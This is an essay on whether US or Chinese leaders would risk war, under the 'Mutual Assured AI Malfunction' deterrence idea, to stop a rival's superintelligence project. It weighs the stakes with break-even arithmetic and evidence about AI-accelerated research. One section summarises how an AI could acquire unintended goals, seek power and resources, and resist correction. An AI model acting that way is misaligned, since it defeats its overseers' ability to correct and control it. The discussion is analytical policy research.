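# Would national leaders judge a rival's AGI project worth risking war?

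## What would a leader be deciding, and why do the perceived stakes matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that several American companies explicitly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all such tasks, and that some actors abroad want them too. Such systems might bring great military and economic power. Some strategists therefore expect governments to treat a rival's AGI project much as they have treated a rival's nuclear programme, by trying to slow it, bargain over it or, at the extreme, destroy it. Whether a threat to destroy it would deter anyone depends on what the leader making the threat expects to lose if the project succeeds. That expectation rests on the beliefs of a few people in Washington and Beijing, who may be wrong about what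 AGI would do.

Definitions of AGI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a demanding one, under which AGI would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It also notes that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. On the loosest definitions, a leader could learn that a rival "has AGI" and have no reason for alarm. Most arguments about attacking a rival's project concern superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or the short step from AGI to superintelligence.

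### The options

Suppose an intelligence chief tells a head of state that a rival is months away from superintelligence. The leader could accept the news and prepare to live with it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a version of this for the United States, built on making its own AI industry resilient. The leader could instead compete, trying to get there first or close behind. Or the leader could bargain, perhaps over mutual limits or a promise by the leading state to respect the other's sovereignty.

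The next options are sabotage and open attack, with no sharp line between them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks the possible measures by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, followed by unattributed sabotage (such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables), the assassination of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes. The most severe are tactical nuclear strikes and high-altitude nuclear detonations meant to burn out electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks the likelihood of China using a measure falls steeply as its severity rises.

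Any of these would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. A pre-emptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to strike. Training a model in a data centre does not signal an imminent strike the way a missile on a launch pad might. Writers on AI often use "preemption" for both kinds of attack, which can obscure how much a leader would have to justify.

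A threat to do any of this deters only if it is credible. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, divides credibility into capability and will. The threatened state must believe that the other side has the means to act and that it would act despite the consequences for itself. Much of the debate about AI sabotage concerns capability, and there is less evidence about will. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists whether world leaders would pursue aggressive sabotage as an open research question. It notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that past sabotage typically took place in wartime.

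### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The argument started in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that great powers will end up in this situation anyway, and that it is worth stabilising with agreed ladders of escalation and ways to verify what each side is building.

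The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can still devastate the other after a first strike. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation builds the next. A small lead could then become a very large one. The developers might also lose control of the resulting system and be unable to stop it from acting against their wishes. A rival government has reason to fear both outcomes, whichever is more likely.

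In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney break the argument into steps, with the United States in the lead and China making the threats. The argument assumes that superintelligence would bring world domination, that China would rather risk war than accept American domination, and that the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. It concludes that both countries would hold back and remain at peace.

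The two middle steps require different attitudes to war. Chinese leaders must fear domination more than the risk of war, and American leaders must fear war more than they want supremacy. These attitudes are compatible, because one side is avoiding a loss and the other is giving up a gain. But a leader who fears a rival's AI enough to start a war over it would be hard to deter from building one. MAIM depends on each government being willing to risk war to stop a rival's project but unwilling to risk it to continue its own.

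### A break-even calculation

Simple arithmetic shows what must be true for the premise about China's leaders (or America's, with the roles reversed) to hold. Let *p* be the probability the leader assigns to the rival's project causing the feared loss. Let *L* be the size of that loss, *s* the chance that an attack prevents it, and *C* the expected harm from attacking, including the risk of escalation, measured on the same scale as *L*.

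A leader who accepts the project expects to lose *p* × *L*. A leader who attacks pays *C* for certain, and still suffers the loss if the attack fails, which adds *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. Attacking is the better choice only if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

and so the break-even probability, the point at which the two choices are equally bad, is *C*/(*sL*).

Suppose *C* = 20 and *s* = 0.6. If the leader thinks the stakes are enormous, say *L* = 100, the break-even probability is 20/60, so the leader must be more than 33% sure that the loss is coming for the attack to be worthwhile. If the leader thinks the stakes are serious but bearable, say *L* = 30, the break-even probability is 20/18, or 1.11. That is greater than 1, so even certainty would not justify the attack. The same is true for any loss smaller than about 33.

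These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. The table adds a hardened target and a cheap, weak option such as a cyberattack.

| Option | Break-even if *L* = 100 | If *L* = 60 | If *L* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack (*C* = 20, *s* = 0.6) | 33% | 56% | never worth it |
| Open attack on a hardened project (*C* = 20, *s* = 0.3) | 67% | never worth it | never worth it |
| Covert sabotage (*C* = 2, *s* = 0.1) | 20% | 33% | 67% |

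Covert sabotage can make sense to a leader who would never consider missiles. Even if governments hacked each other's AI laboratories, we could therefore infer little about whether they would bomb them. A leader who has the option of sabotage also needs to be more certain before preferring open attack. With *L* = 100, a leader who could choose either should prefer open attack only when more than 36% sure.

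Most of *C* is the risk of a wider war. If the only harm were a one-in-five chance of a nuclear war exactly as bad as domination, *C* would be 20. For a leader who thinks nuclear war would be three times as bad as domination, the same chance makes *C* 60, and the break-even probability for an open attack rises from 33% to 100%. So a leader can regard a rival's superintelligence as a disaster and still have no reason to strike, if they think nuclear war would be sufficiently worse.

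The probability *p* also combines several separate beliefs. Patell and Guest list three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that not even a nuclear-armed state could effectively resist), that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If a leader is 70% sure of the first, of the second given the first, and of the third given both, *p* is 34%, just above the threshold for attacking in the *L* = 100 case. At 60% each, *p* is 22%, which is below the threshold. Fear of loss of control would raise *p*, since that danger doesn't depend on American intentions.

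Their appendix contains a formal game that comes close to this calculation. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage and may be restrained or aggressive, and the other must choose whether to fight first. The second state loses *c* if it fights and *V* if it is exploited. If it learns nothing more about its rival, it should fight when the probability of facing an aggressive state exceeds *c*/*V*, which is the break-even formula for an attack that always works. But *V* is larger than *c* by assumption, which is reasonable for a study of how to reassure a frightened rival. The game therefore can't be used to determine whether the second state is frightened enough to fight in the first place, which is the point in dispute over MAIM.

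The formula compares attacking now with doing nothing, so it leaves out bargaining, competing and the value of waiting until more is known. Including these would make an immediate attack look worse.

### What the rival thinks the leader thinks

Deterrence also depends on the rival's estimate of the leader's *p* and *L*, which the rival cannot see. By the arithmetic above, a Chinese leader who puts *p* at 50% and *L* at 100 would attack. If Washington guesses that this leader puts *L* at 30, it will take the threat for a bluff, continue its project, and get a war that it thought impossible. Conversely, a leader who would never strike can still deter a rival that overestimates the leader's fear. Delaney sees a real risk that a serious threat would be mistaken for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

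The threatened state can also change an attacker's calculation. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of promising massive retaliation in advance and hardening AI facilities. The promise raises *C* and the hardening lowers *s*. In the table, halving *s* doubles the certainty that an attacker needs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, the only deterrent left is the threat of missile strikes. Leaders would then have only the option that requires the strongest belief in the stakes.

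### The dispute over the premise

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would believe what MAIM requires them to believe. A leader would have to know that domination was coming and also be willing to risk war over it, and either condition could fail. They write that training AI models is normal and legitimate while firing missiles at data centres is unacceptable, and a government would have to reverse both judgments. Leaders would also have to be very confident in the theory of superintelligence, rather than just find it plausible, while the technology was still developing and their own programme was perhaps not far behind. In the terms used above, Wildeford and Delaney expect *p* to stay low even if *L* would be enormous.

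The objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, bears more on the other terms. It holds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also holds that intelligence about the rival's progress would hardly be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. If both sides relied on such threats anyway, the commentary warns, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr restates the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and adds that neither government currently seems to think in MAIM's terms, though a single dramatic threshold on the way to superintelligence could change that.

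Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, argue that national security establishments will understand the stakes. Spies and cyber commands need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. Many American security analysts already know the arguments, they say, and it would be unwise to assume that Chinese analysts are less alert. They expect norms to adapt to strategic realities, as norms did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would bring a nuclear response.

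This argument is persuasive about less escalatory actions such as hacking, but weaker on open attack. An agency that already hacks its rivals will go on doing so and, judging by the table, needs no extreme beliefs to continue. But several steps separate an analyst grasping the argument for a strike from a president ordering one. The people of 1930 changed their minds about nuclear deterrence only after two cities had been destroyed, and leaders have had no comparable demonstration of superintelligence.

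After both sides had made their case, Delaney estimated a roughly 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives about a 60% chance that it will take action that sets American AI back by at least six months, so the chance of both is about 42%. A further 60% chance that the United States then backs down brings the odds for MAIM as a whole to about 25%. These are one analyst's judgments. They also count cyberattacks alone if they cause enough delay, so the implied odds of an open attack are lower, perhaps much lower.

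Rendall and colleagues likewise think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, but they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a leader might do so again if the rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves very quickly. By then there may be little time left to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give such a process months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. MIRI thinks the process could plausibly outpace any response, and says that a state that waited for it would be reacting about as late as it possibly could.

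## What could a rival's superhuman AI take away: survival, primacy or prosperity?

The break-even calculation uses a single number, *L*, for everything a leader fears, but a country could lose several different things to a rival's AI. The state could lose its independence. Its rulers could lose power even if the country survived. It could lose primacy, meaning its rank among states and its ability to get its way abroad, or it could lose prosperity. And if the rival lost control of its own AI, everyone might suffer, including the rival. A leader who would risk nuclear war to avoid conquest would hardly do so to avoid losing a few points of economic growth.

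Arguments about AGI often fail to distinguish these losses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. That could mean conquest by China or the end of American leadership, and the two would justify very different risks. *AI National Security Scenarios* instead lists relative economic and military decline, global tyranny and loss of control as separate dangers.

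### How AGI would turn into power

AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, as Jacob Stokes notes in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A country that built AGI would still have to apply it to specific, valuable tasks at a lower cost than other ways of doing them, and Stokes thinks that could sometimes be unworkable.

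Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. It could speed up growth and expand production. It could give one country more influence over what people around the world read and believe. It could provide new military capabilities. It could be misaligned on a large scale or escape control. Finally, it could have political effects as societies react to these changes. Stokes expects all five mechanisms to work in complicated ways and run into limits.

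The need to turn capability into something useful limits all five. An AGI that designs a better drone still needs a factory to build it and an army that can use it. Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics of rapid change make the same objection, arguing that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production. So a leader who hears that a rival has AGI knows rather little about what their own country will lose, or when.

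How long the rival has AGI to itself matters too. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. The phases could blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. Stokes's report recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if a country that comes second can still recover.

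### Survival of the state

Several steps must succeed for a rival to use AI to end a nuclear-armed state's independence by force. The AI must help design new weapons or cyber tools, and the rival must build them in quantity. These weapons or tools must then find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces, or stop its missiles in flight. Finally, the rival must make demands that the disarmed state cannot refuse. If even a few warheads survive, conquest probably remains too dangerous to try.

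Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that the stakes of AI competition depend on whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence. If deterrence holds, they argued, even a very advanced state will struggle to impose its preferences on a nuclear-armed adversary. If it fails, the state that owns the AI could threaten and dominate others as no state has before. Whether AI could undermine deterrence is a disputed technical question, and there are reasons for doubt. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, notes that even an AGI would have no reliable way into computers that are physically cut off from networks.

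A country might also lose its independence without being attacked. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing much faster than everyone else, without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. The analysis sets aside whether other countries would attack to prevent this. They would find an attack hard to justify, because the only provocation would be the leader's economic success.

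Wealth alone may not be enough to take away a nuclear state's sovereignty. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of North Korea, which resists coercion despite a 1,000-fold economic disadvantage against the United States and South Korea combined. That gap is far larger than anyone expects between America and China in the near future. The example is imperfect because North Korea also has China's backing and can hit Seoul with artillery. Its enemies' wealth also has not yet bought them a safe way to disarm it, whereas people fear AGI might provide one.

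Washington has less reason than Beijing to fear for its survival. The United States has oceans on either side and a very large nuclear arsenal, and it is hard to describe a plausible way for China to conquer it, even with AGI. China's arsenal is much smaller, though growing quickly, and American forces and allies sit close to its coast, so a Chinese planner can more easily imagine a disarming strike by the United States.

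### Survival of the regime

A state survives if its people keep their territory and govern themselves independently, even if the regime, meaning the people or party in charge, loses power. Iraq still exists, but Saddam Hussein's government fell in 2003 and its successors hanged him. Russia also survived the fall of the Soviet Communist Party. A rival's AI could therefore threaten the Chinese Communist Party's survival even if no foreign soldier entered China.

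The Party already thinks about foreign information as a matter of regime survival. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in *China's United Front and Propaganda Work* (2023) that Party leaders believe the regime's survival depends on influencing how the outside world views and deals with China. The Atlantic Council's *China's Weaponization of the Global Information Environment* (2024) similarly describes Beijing as believing that it must control and dominate the information domain for the regime to survive. A report covered by The Washington Times (2024) found that China's military justifies its social media operations by citing the fear that the United States wants to undermine communist rule. These are all American descriptions of Chinese thinking, and none of them is about AGI. But they are consistent with one another, and leaders who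 worry about foreign broadcasts could easily come to worry about a foreign superintelligence.

Suppose an American AGI could hold persuasive private conversations, in written and spoken Chinese, with hundreds of millions of people. It would first have to get past China's internet controls, perhaps with the help of cyberattacks on the censorship system. The Party would then lose control only if enough people changed their minds and acted together, or enough officials changed sides.

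The early steps look easier than the later ones. In 2024 an American intelligence official, also quoted in The Washington Times, called AI an accelerant of influence operations and "not yet a revolutionary influence tool". That judgment is becoming dated. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues which found that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. Still, winning an argument in an experiment is much easier than toppling a one-party state that has police, informers and its own AI, and whose censors can use better AI just as dissidents can.

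Falling far behind a booming American economy could also threaten the Party's rule, which many scholars of China think depends partly on rising living standards. According to The Wire China, long-term development goals are central to China's AI ambitions, and a major aim is to move the economy away from low-cost exports. But falling that far behind would take years, and the Party could use that time to copy whatever worked.

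Beijing also has reason to take the possibility of hostile American intentions seriously. Rendall and colleagues read Aschenbrenner as assuming that an America with superintelligence could either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese regime with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner doesn't speak for the American government, but a Chinese official who read his essay could understandably see regime change as a possible use of American superintelligence.

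A regime in danger could accept a gamble that makes no sense for the nation. A dictator who expects to be overthrown and killed may have little more to lose from a nuclear war than from the overthrow, but the country would lose vastly more from the war. This applies only when the rulers think their fall is close and likely. A Party that feels secure at home would be risking that security by going to war, and a nuclear war would very probably end its rule too.

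An American president weighs the personal stakes differently, because presidents expect to leave office anyway. The American counterpart of regime survival is survival of the constitutional system, which may be threatened from within. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. The Party could also face a threat at home. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) describes a party-state that does not tolerate independent power centres, and an AGI in the hands of a Chinese company might become one. Bombing the rival's data centres would not reduce either danger.

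### Primacy and prosperity

Washington would most plausibly lose rank, influence and wealth. *Red Lines* describes the threats Chinese AI already poses. Chinese AI could strengthen China's armed forces and cyber operations, and it raises concerns about biological weapons. It helps with censorship, surveillance, espionage and influence campaigns. It could also drive Chinese industrial dominance and make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

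The dependence builds up gradually. At least seven Chinese developers release capable models that anyone can download, and they charge less for access than American companies do. As businesses and governments build these models into their systems, Beijing gains leverage over those users and new openings for spying, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", as the report puts it. Yaqiu Wang argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) that the Party's information controls are embedded in Chinese models and can spread at scale as other countries adopt them.

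An attack would be a poor remedy for most of this, because destroying the data centre that trained a model wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. It would also do little to improve America's reputation among the countries whose loyalty was at stake.

A rival's economic growth is the other main way a state could lose primacy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. In some simulations the follower catches up because ideas spread and investment takes time. In others the feedback turns a modest lead into extreme dominance, which can happen even without an intelligence explosion. The model covers only the case where AGI goes well for its owner,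 because it assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it.

Being overtaken is different from becoming poor, however. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares an economy that fully embraces AI agents with one that uses AI only as a set of narrow tools. From simulations covering 2025 to 2045, RAND suggests that the economy with agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Imagine two countries of equal size, one growing at 2% a year and the other at 5.8%. After 20 years the faster one is about twice as large as the slower one. But the slower one is still 49% richer than when it started, and its voters or Party members may be reasonably content. It has lost primacy while gaining prosperity. (In some of the simulations the gap is several orders of magnitude, which would be harder to shrug off.)

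A rival with AGI could also make people in other countries poorer in absolute terms, for instance if its exports wiped out whole industries or if it used their dependence to extract concessions. Tariffs, subsidies and home-grown AI are the obvious responses, and they are far cheaper than war.

Countries have often given up primacy without fighting. By the end of the nineteenth century, the American economy had overtaken Britain's. Under American pressure, Britain accepted arbitration of a border dispute with Venezuela in the 1890s. In 1901 it agreed that the United States could build and run a canal across Central America alone, and in 1922 it accepted American parity in battleships. British leaders did not think remaining the world's leading power was worth a war with the United States.

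Britain had unusual reasons to be relaxed about the rise of the United States. Germany was closer and more threatening, the United States shared Britain's language and much of its politics, and the change took decades. Washington would have none of these reasons to relax if China pulled ahead in AGI, and it might have only a few years to adjust. German leaders before 1914 reacted very differently to Russia's growth, and some preferred war soon to war later. But they feared the growing army on their border as well as a loss of rank.

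So far Beijing has tolerated being behind in AI. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) reported that at a CNAS event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead had not already been more destabilising, since a Chinese leader who believed the AI laboratories' claims should find it nearly intolerable. The panel largely left the question unanswered. AEI pointed out that Chinese policymakers care much more about spreading AI through the economy in the near term. If that's right, Beijing has mostly been treating AI as a matter of prosperity, which countries don't usually start wars over.

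### Would leaders choose nuclear war over losing sovereignty?

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, takes the opposite view of the stakes. It argues that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where each knows that AGI is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first. States will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider guaranteed defeat and loss of sovereignty worse. Everyone bears the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, so the paper argues that it is rational to ignore the risk.

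The conclusion about racing may be right, but racing doesn't prove that leaders would rather be dead than dominated. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 and domination by the rival as a loss of 60. The rival is racing, with a 30% chance of killing everyone. A state that stays out can expect a loss of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72. If it joins in, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40%, but it has an even chance of winning if catastrophe doesn't happen. Its expected loss is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 60 = 58. So it races, even though it considers extinction much worse than domination. (The numbers are invented, and different ones would make staying out the better choice.)

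The same caution applies to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take it to mean that people saw losing to an adversary as worse than *risking* nuclear war. Plenty of leaders have accepted some risk of nuclear war, which is very different from accepting the war itself. A leader could accept a 5% chance of war to avoid domination but refuse a 50% chance.

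People make enormous sacrifices for sovereignty, as the British did in 1940 and Ukrainians have since 2022, but they do so in the hope that their country will survive. A large nuclear war would probably destroy the country, and with it the sovereignty its leader was trying to protect.

The Soviet collapse is some evidence against the Lowy argument. Between 1989 and 1991, Soviet leaders lost their empire in Eastern Europe, then the Party's monopoly on power, then the state itself. They had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads but did not use them to prevent any of this. The parallel is loose, since the causes were largely internal and there was no single foreign project to strike. But the leaders of a nuclear superpower did let it lose almost everything short of its people's lives.

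Loss of sovereignty also comes in degrees. A state might have to accept the leading state's rules on AI or give way over Taiwan, or, at the extreme, it might be occupied. A threat to go to war is most believable when the state faces occupation, but that outcome would also require a rival's AI to achieve the most.

### Harm to everyone

If a rival loses control of its AI, the harm may not stop at its borders. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers may give an AI goals that differ from what they meant, or training may produce the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. Power, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system has reasons to seek them and to resist correction. It could harm people without hating them, simply by using resources they need. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking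 AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

Human extinction is the one loss that could be worse than nuclear war for almost any leader, whatever they think about sovereignty or the Party. Many people would probably survive a nuclear war, at least in countries far from the fighting, but a hostile or indifferent superintelligence might kill everyone. A leader who really expected a rival's project to do that, and saw no other way to stop it, would have a stronger case for attack than one who feared only domination.

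But a leader who fears that any superintelligence might escape control must worry about the project at home as well as the rival's. Destroying the rival's data centres while work continued at home would remove only one source of danger. It might also drive the rival's surviving researchers to work in secret and in a hurry, with less attention to safety. Over the long run, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a strike may only delay the danger.

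For this reason, fear of losing control can support an agreement to stop. In the racing example above, each state had good reason to join a race that might kill it, but if both stopped, neither would face extinction or domination. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a game-theoretic model. In that model, a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest when the feared harm from losing control exceeds the benefits of supremacy, given how safe the technology seems and how uncertain it is that anyone can build it. Smaller benefits for the winner and some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible both make cooperation more attractive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding shared risks such as misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation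 on nonproliferation.

Some people who plan for AGI take seriously a future in which both countries lose. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) developed eight scenarios for RAND, drawing on 26 interviews. Two scenarios empower the United States, two empower its adversaries, two disempower both sides, and two end with AGI development halted. The team chose the scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so the even split is not an estimate of the odds.

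Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject an agreement altogether, stressing that states are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify their power. A leader who shares that view, and thinks the danger of losing control of AI is small, will see a moratorium as giving up primacy for nothing. Even a leader who feared that danger would need a way to check that the other side had stopped. Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether states could verify such an agreement and whether they would accept the monitoring it required. If they wouldn't, a leader convinced that the rival's AI would kill everyone would be left with sabotage or attack.

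## Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Leaders are most likely to risk war to prevent conquest or the overthrow of their regime. A rival could inflict either only if its lead in AI became too large for anyone to resist, and strategists disagree about whether that could happen. Some think sole possession of superintelligence would be like having the only modern army in the world. Others expect a useful advantage that competitors would soon copy or work around.

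The gap between two countries' AI capabilities matters more than how advanced either country is. If the United States and China had equally good superintelligence and equally many chips to run it on, neither could easily dominate the other. In 1991, American forces routed a large Iraqi army using computers much weaker than a modern phone, because Iraq had nothing comparable. A leader therefore needs to know how far behind their country is, and whether it is falling further behind.

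### The case for a decisive lead

The argument starts with AI research. Companies improve their models with more computing power ("compute") and better algorithms. Human researchers have found most of the algorithms, and good researchers are scarce. If AI systems take over this work, progress could speed up as the models improve. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is what Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter.

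A short lead could grow large if AI speeds up the leader's progress, as some rough arithmetic shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lead is about 8 points. If AI doubled the leader's pace and did nothing for the follower, the gap after a year would be 22 points, which the follower would need 19 months to cover at its own pace. If the leader's pace then doubled again, the gap a year later would be 64 points, or more than four and a half years of progress for the follower. Nobody knows how much military advantage a point represents, and a real follower would probably speed up too. But even if both sides moved four times as fast as today and the lead stayed at seven months, the gap would be 33 points.

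*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, distinguishes two kinds of military advantage that a state could gain from better AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. It might have a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that burn out electronics, or far better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and could then demand whatever it liked.

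A strategic monopoly requires destroying the other side's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons that survive a nuclear attack. Countries protect this ability by hiding weapons in submarines and on mobile land launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent", exposing submarines, and might locate every mobile launcher. It could also deceive commanders, or make missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

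Jim Mitre of RAND gave a Senate subcommittee a similar warning about "wonder weapons". Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, gives the example of an AI so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's defences that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. But Mitre's version would disable only the victim's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks, so the victim would still have its missiles unless the attack also reached the systems that command them.

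No single one of these weapons has to be likely for the argument to work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, so its owner could pursue every idea on the list at once, along with others that nobody has thought of. They compare a nation with sole possession of it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. (Cortés also had a great many local allies and the help of smallpox, so superior technology was only part of the story.)

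### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

There is now evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

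A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers can do. Cotra (2026) estimates that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from compute and algorithms. If each used to supply half, and compute is still growing at the same rate, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

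Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows only with the square root of labour, so doubling it requires four times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at very roughly a tenfold speed-up, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra writes that if the process compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

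The central estimate is much less certain than this reasoning might suggest. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than messier work. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the main evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's index has also risen in a straight line since late 2024, with no visible take-off. A line fitted to the whole period could hide a recent speed-up, and the most capable models may be unreleased, but the public record alone would not convince a sceptical president.

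In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If people with privileged access can't be sure whether a company has passed its own threshold, a foreign intelligence service will probably struggle too. A leader who planned to strike at the start of recursive self-improvement might not recognise it for months.

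### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates put China's best models between four and nine months behind America's. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. More recently StanislavKrym, a commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), used Epoch's index to show that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from October, six months earlier. Epoch AI also reports a lag of only four months since January 2026, but that figure compares models that anyone can download with models that companies keep closed, rather than Chinese models with American ones.

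Other reports suggest the two countries are almost level. Stanford's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with an American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put it at around 3% in October.

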